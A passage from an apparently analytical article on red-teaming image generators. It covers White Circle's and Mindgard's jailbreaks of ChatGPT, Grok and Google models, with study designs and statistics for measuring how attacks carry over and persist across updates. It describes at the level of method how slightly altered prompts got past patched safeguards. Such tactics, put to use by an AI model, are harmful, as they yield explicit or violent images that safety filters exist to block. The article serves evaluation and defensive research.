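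The judging methods may also differ. OpenAI used automatic labels. EURweb says White Circle used criteria calibrated against human reviewers, which could describe either its automatic judge or a full human check. If the new figures come from the automatic judge, they should be compared with that judge's earlier rates, 15.8% for Nano Banana 2 and 5.06% for GPT-Image-2, which would make both increases roughly half as large as reported.

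Even with the same judge and denominator, the tests could give different results because their prompts were selected differently. OpenAI's fixed set measures how well a new version handles requests the company has already thought of. White Circle's attack is designed to find new weaknesses in each system. A developer could improve a model on the first test while making it worse on the second, for instance by training it on prompts like those in the fixed set and making it better at following unusual instructions.

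Chance affects the results of a search more than the results of a fixed set of prompts. In their preprint, Kharlapenko and colleagues repeated the search three times on their local setup but report no repeats on the commercial services. With only one search on each version, testers can't tell whether a model is weaker or the search was luckier.

Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports two possible explanations from White Circle for the higher rates. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or developers may have put capabilities ahead of safeguards. Watson notes that neither is proven. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* supports the first explanation. It warns that generators that understand language better may bring greater safety risks than diffusion models.

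OpenAI's results suggest that better understanding can also help. Flare turned 79.4% of the adversarial prompts into safe images, compared with 75.2% for Images 2.0. But for sexual content, the safe share was only 14.5% on Flare and 10.4% on the other two, so nearly all the protection came from blocking. If an attack gets past those blocks, the model may do little to prevent an unsafe image.

Neither test describes OpenAI's latest version. The updates on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now include a system card for ChatGPT Images 2.6.

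### The 13% headline

The 13% figure in the September preprint's abstract came from DALL·E 3 alone, whose rate was 13.33%. The comparable rate for GPT-Image-2 was 3.27%. Press reports applied the 13% figure to systems with lower rates. Infobae reported that OpenAI's image generators had produced explicit content in 13% of attempts, and Watson gave the same figure for tests that included DALL·E 3, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2. A reader of these reports would naturally apply the figure to the current ChatGPT.

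OpenAI removed DALL·E 3 from its API about four months before the preprint appeared, so the headline figure described a model that developers could no longer get from the company.

The word "attempts" is also misleading, because 13.33% is a share of prompts, and each prompt had three images. As a share of images, the rate could be as low as 4.4%. Some of this confusion comes from the preprint's abstract, which names all three systems and then says that the attack reaches "up to 13%".

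### A patch that stopped one prompt

A finding can also go out of date between releases, when a provider blocks the reported prompt. In June 2026, the BBC described a ChatGPT jailbreak from Mindgard, a British red-teaming start-up. Mindgard had slightly altered a popular prompt that, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026), was originally a joke. The prompt did not ask for violence or nudity, but ChatGPT responded with gory and sexualised pictures.

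IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S\*\* Crime Scene' Images* reports that Mindgard told OpenAI about the problem in May and received an automated reply. Mindgard's researchers believe OpenAI later tried to block the prompt, but they say minor changes got around the block. When the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company added more safeguards against "this type of prompt", but Mindgard said small changes still worked.

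If Mindgard is right, the patch blocked the exact prompt but not the strategy. A tester who sent only that prompt would have succeeded in May and failed in June, and might have concluded that OpenAI had fixed the weakness.

The press accounts don't give the number of variants Mindgard tried or the share that succeeded. A patch that cut the variants' success rate from 80% to 5%, for example, would be a real improvement, but Mindgard could still truthfully say that some variants worked.

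The jailbreak also worked on another company's product. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Mindgard got similar pictures from Grok in July. This is evidence of carry-over between two commercial systems, but it may not have been a demanding test, because Grok had been producing sexualised images in response to plain requests only six months earlier.

An earlier case went the same way. According to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), the company found a way to make ChatGPT sexualise pictures of real people on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published the finding on 19 February. OpenAI later said it had dealt with the problem, but in June the researchers said another method still worked.

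Services can also become stricter without a new version name. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a customer in the lingerie trade complains that Google's model suddenly began rejecting product pictures after months of normal use. This is one unverified complaint, but if it is accurate, a test from the previous month would have given a different result under the same model name. A report of a commercial test should therefore state the test date as well as the model version.

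Findings on open models last much longer, because anyone who keeps the weights, filters and settings can repeat the test years later and get nearly the same images. But each update to a commercial service makes those findings less useful for predicting what the service will do.

### A matched study

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) applied one protocol to seven models, including the image generators Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5. It argues that fragmented testing has made it hard to tell whether more capable models are also safer. Measuring carry-over also requires a common protocol, as well as pairs of systems with known differences.

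| Comparison | What differs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Open model without filters, then with known filters | only the filters | how many successes those filters stop |
| Filtered open model, then a commercial service | the generator and most safeguards | how well the local stand-in predicts the service |
| Older and newer versions of the service | everything in the update | whether the finding outlasts the update |
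| App and developer interface | the access route | whether a result applies to both |

Most published studies of carry-over do not test the open model with filters added. Without that test, a drop from 70% on the open model to 5% on a service could come from the filters, the generator or both. If adding ordinary filters to the open model brings the rate down to 8%, the service's hidden safeguards may add little for these prompts. The last comparison tests the access route, which can matter, as AI or Not claimed in its audit of fake identity documents.

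Each system needs to receive the same prompts:

- direct requests for forbidden images, with no attempt to disguise them
- harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones
- attack prompts that succeeded on the open model
- attack prompts that failed on the open model.

The direct requests show whether an attack is needed at all. The harmless requests show whether a service became safer or just refused more. If an update halves the attack success rate but raises refusals of harmless requests from 5% to 40%, the service is somewhat safer but much less useful for harmless requests.

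Because image generation involves chance, the study has to measure how often successful prompts work again on the system where the team found them. Suppose 400 prompts each produced a forbidden image on an open model. A second run on the same model succeeds with 280 (70%), and a run on a commercial service succeeds with 20 (5%). The 5% should be compared with 70% rather than 100%, because even the original model did not produce a forbidden image every time. The study also needs a baseline from the prompts that failed on the open model. If only 1% of those work on the service, then success on the open model is still a useful warning sign.

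To test whether strategies carry over, and not only exact prompts, the team needs to use the open-model strategies to write new prompts for each service, with the same number of attempts on each. It can then compare the success rate with that of a search that starts without any open-model findings. If both searches succeed 5% of the time, the open-model strategies did not help.

The most informative way to compare two versions is to send the prompts found on each version to both. The higher rate White Circle found on Flare could mean that the update created a weakness, or that the search on GPT-Image-2 missed one that was already there. If the prompts found on Flare also worked on GPT-Image-2, the second explanation would be more likely. The team would need to run all four tests within a few days of each other, while the provider still offers the older version.

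One judge, with fixed written criteria, should score every image. Kharlapenko and colleagues froze their criteria before the reported comparisons but made minor adjustments for some stronger systems, which slightly weakens comparisons between systems. A judge that runs as a commercial service can also change during the study. The team can avoid this by saving the images and scoring them all at the end, or by using an open-weight judge.

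People should then review the images without knowing which system or method produced them. They also need to check a random sample of the images the judge passed in order to estimate how many violations it missed. This work can be distressing. The Mindgard researcher who found the ChatGPT jailbreak said some of the pictures had left him "shaken, and in tears", IBTimes UK reports. Sampling and blurring reduce how much of this material reviewers have to see.

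OpenAI's API can already report which stage blocked a prompt. If a provider cooperated, its staff could also label a sample of the blocked images to show whether the generator had the weakness. OpenAI gave separate results for its prompt and image layers in the Images 2.0 card but merged them into one "blocked" category in the 2.5 card.

### How many prompts a study needs

Zero successes do not establish a rate of zero. If each prompt independently has probability p of success, the chance of seeing none in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

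upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n.

After 300 failed attempts in a row, the upper bound on the success rate is 1.0%. At that rate, a service that receives millions of forbidden requests could still produce many forbidden images.

Comparing two systems takes more prompts when the rates are low or close together. A common standard is to accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and to require an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the power). For true rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of prompts per system is

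n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The constant 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. The formula gives 157 prompts per system for rates of 9.5% and 20.7%, and 403 for rates of 3.3% and 7.8%. A slightly more exact version gives the first two rows of this table.

| Difference to detect | Prompts per system |
|---|---|
| 9.5% and 20.7% (Nano Banana 2 and 2.1) | about 160 |
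| 3.3% and 7.8% (GPT-Image-2 and Flare) | about 405 |
| 1.64% and 1.09% (Images 2.0 and Sunburst) | about 7,000 |
| 1.64% and 1.41% (Images 2.0 and Flare) | about 45,000 |

At three images per prompt, 405 prompts require 1,215 image requests per system. Sending both systems the same prompts, as OpenAI did, can reduce the number needed because some of the variation between prompts cancels out. Confirming differences as small as those in OpenAI's overall results would still take a very large test.

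All these numbers assume that the prompts are independent, which attack prompts rarely are. Twenty prompts from one strategy tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than 20 unrelated prompts. Statisticians describe the loss with the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per strategy and ρ measures how similar the outcomes within a strategy are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 20 prompts per strategy and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. The study would need about 790 prompts instead of 405, from about 40 strategies. In the same way, 300 failures from 15 strategies would give an upper bound of nearly 2% instead of 1%.

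Adding more prompts from the same few strategies helps less and less. The later stage of White Circle's attack used five strategies and about 500 prompts per service. If ρ were 0.05, those 500 prompts would give about as much information as 84 independent ones, and adding more from the same five strategies could never raise that figure above 100 (5 ÷ 0.05). If the October follow-up had the same design and the same ρ, the increase on Google's model would be only just statistically significant, and the increase on OpenAI's would not be. The true ρ could be lower or much higher, and White Circle could let others estimate it by publishing the results for each strategy.

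Using more prompts does not replace repeating the search. To measure how easily an attacker can break each version, the team needs several independent searches per version, with each search counted as one observation.

### Access for researchers

Outside researchers can run this study only on services that give them access. Kharlapenko and colleagues left out Midjourney because it has no public API suitable for controlled tests. OpenAI's policies prohibit attempts to bypass its safety systems, so a researcher without permission could lose their account halfway through the study. A ban could also bias the results, because a service is most likely to close an account after the prompts that look most dangerous, and the remaining tests would never run.

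Some developers arrange testers' access themselves. Black Forest Labs did this with Cinder before releasing its open FLUX.2 models, when it could still have changed or withheld the weights. But a developer that chooses and pays the tester may influence what the tester examines and publishes.

White Circle argues that governments should require independent testing because the laboratories set their own standards and publish their own results. White Circle sells such tests and would probably gain from this rule. But OpenAI did write the prompts, run the automatic labelling and report the results for Images 2.5. An outside team with access to the same prompts could check all three steps, and it could check White Circle's follow-up in the same way.

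### What to tell the vendor and the public

Software security researchers usually tell the vendor about a flaw and allow time for a fix before they publish. This is harder with a jailbreak because a provider can quickly block the reported wording without removing the weakness.

Researchers can test the fix by withholding some prompts. For example, a team with 100 prompts based on one strategy could send a random 50 to the provider and keep the rest. If about 20 in each half worked before the fix, and afterwards none of the disclosed prompts work but 18 of the withheld ones still do, the provider has blocked the examples but not the strategy. The team can then share the withheld prompts and write new ones for the next check. Figures like these would have made Mindgard's case much more informative.

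It is also unclear how well the reporting channels work. Mindgard says its report in May got an automated reply. According to the preprint, White Circle coordinates with affected vendors before publication, but Infobae reports that the company shared its results with some laboratories through mutual contacts. Two cases from companies that benefit from publicity are not enough to judge the industry, but a researcher without such contacts would presumably find it harder to reach the right person.

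Researchers also have to decide what to withhold. Kharlapenko and colleagues withhold the successful prompts, the strategies, the unsafe images, and the judge's criteria for hate and suicide. They plan to release the search code, the local test setup, and the criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury, which would let other teams check the method.

It would also let an attacker run the same search. The attack uses a public language model and about 4,000 image requests per service, so withholding the prompts makes misuse slower and more expensive without preventing it. A safer compromise might be to publish the local setup and the judge's criteria but share the search code only with vetted researchers and providers.

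A carry-over study can publish detailed results without revealing working prompts. It can number the prompts and list each one's outcome on each system, along with the strategy it came from, the date, the model version, the moderation setting and the access route. Other researchers could then recalculate the carry-over rates and the design effect, and those who need the text of the prompts could request it under an agreement.

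### Images that researchers must not generate

When testing for sexual images of adults, testers can avoid harming real people by using invented people, as AI Forensics did on Hugging Face. This does not work for child abuse imagery, which can be illegal even if the child does not exist.

In the UK, making an indecent image of a child is a crime, including a realistic computer-generated one, and a research purpose is not a general defence. The matched study above must therefore exclude this category. Planning to delete the results is not enough, since a successful test would already have created the image.

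The British government announced a plan in November 2025 to change the law so that ministers could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for this ability. A university team or security company without authorisation would have no protection under the plan, even if it worked with an authorised tester.

The need for such tests is growing. Watson reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in all of 2025. The foundation wants developers to build protections into their generators and to test new models thoroughly before release.

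Some useful tests don't require generating a forbidden image. A provider can run its prompt checks with the generator switched off and count how many abusive requests the checks would refuse. Child-protection organisations that may lawfully hold known abuse images can help test image classifiers. Researchers can check whether an open model's training data included sexual images of adults, which a generator might combine with ordinary pictures of children. These tests measure individual safeguards or warning signs, so they can't provide a carry-over rate for this harm.
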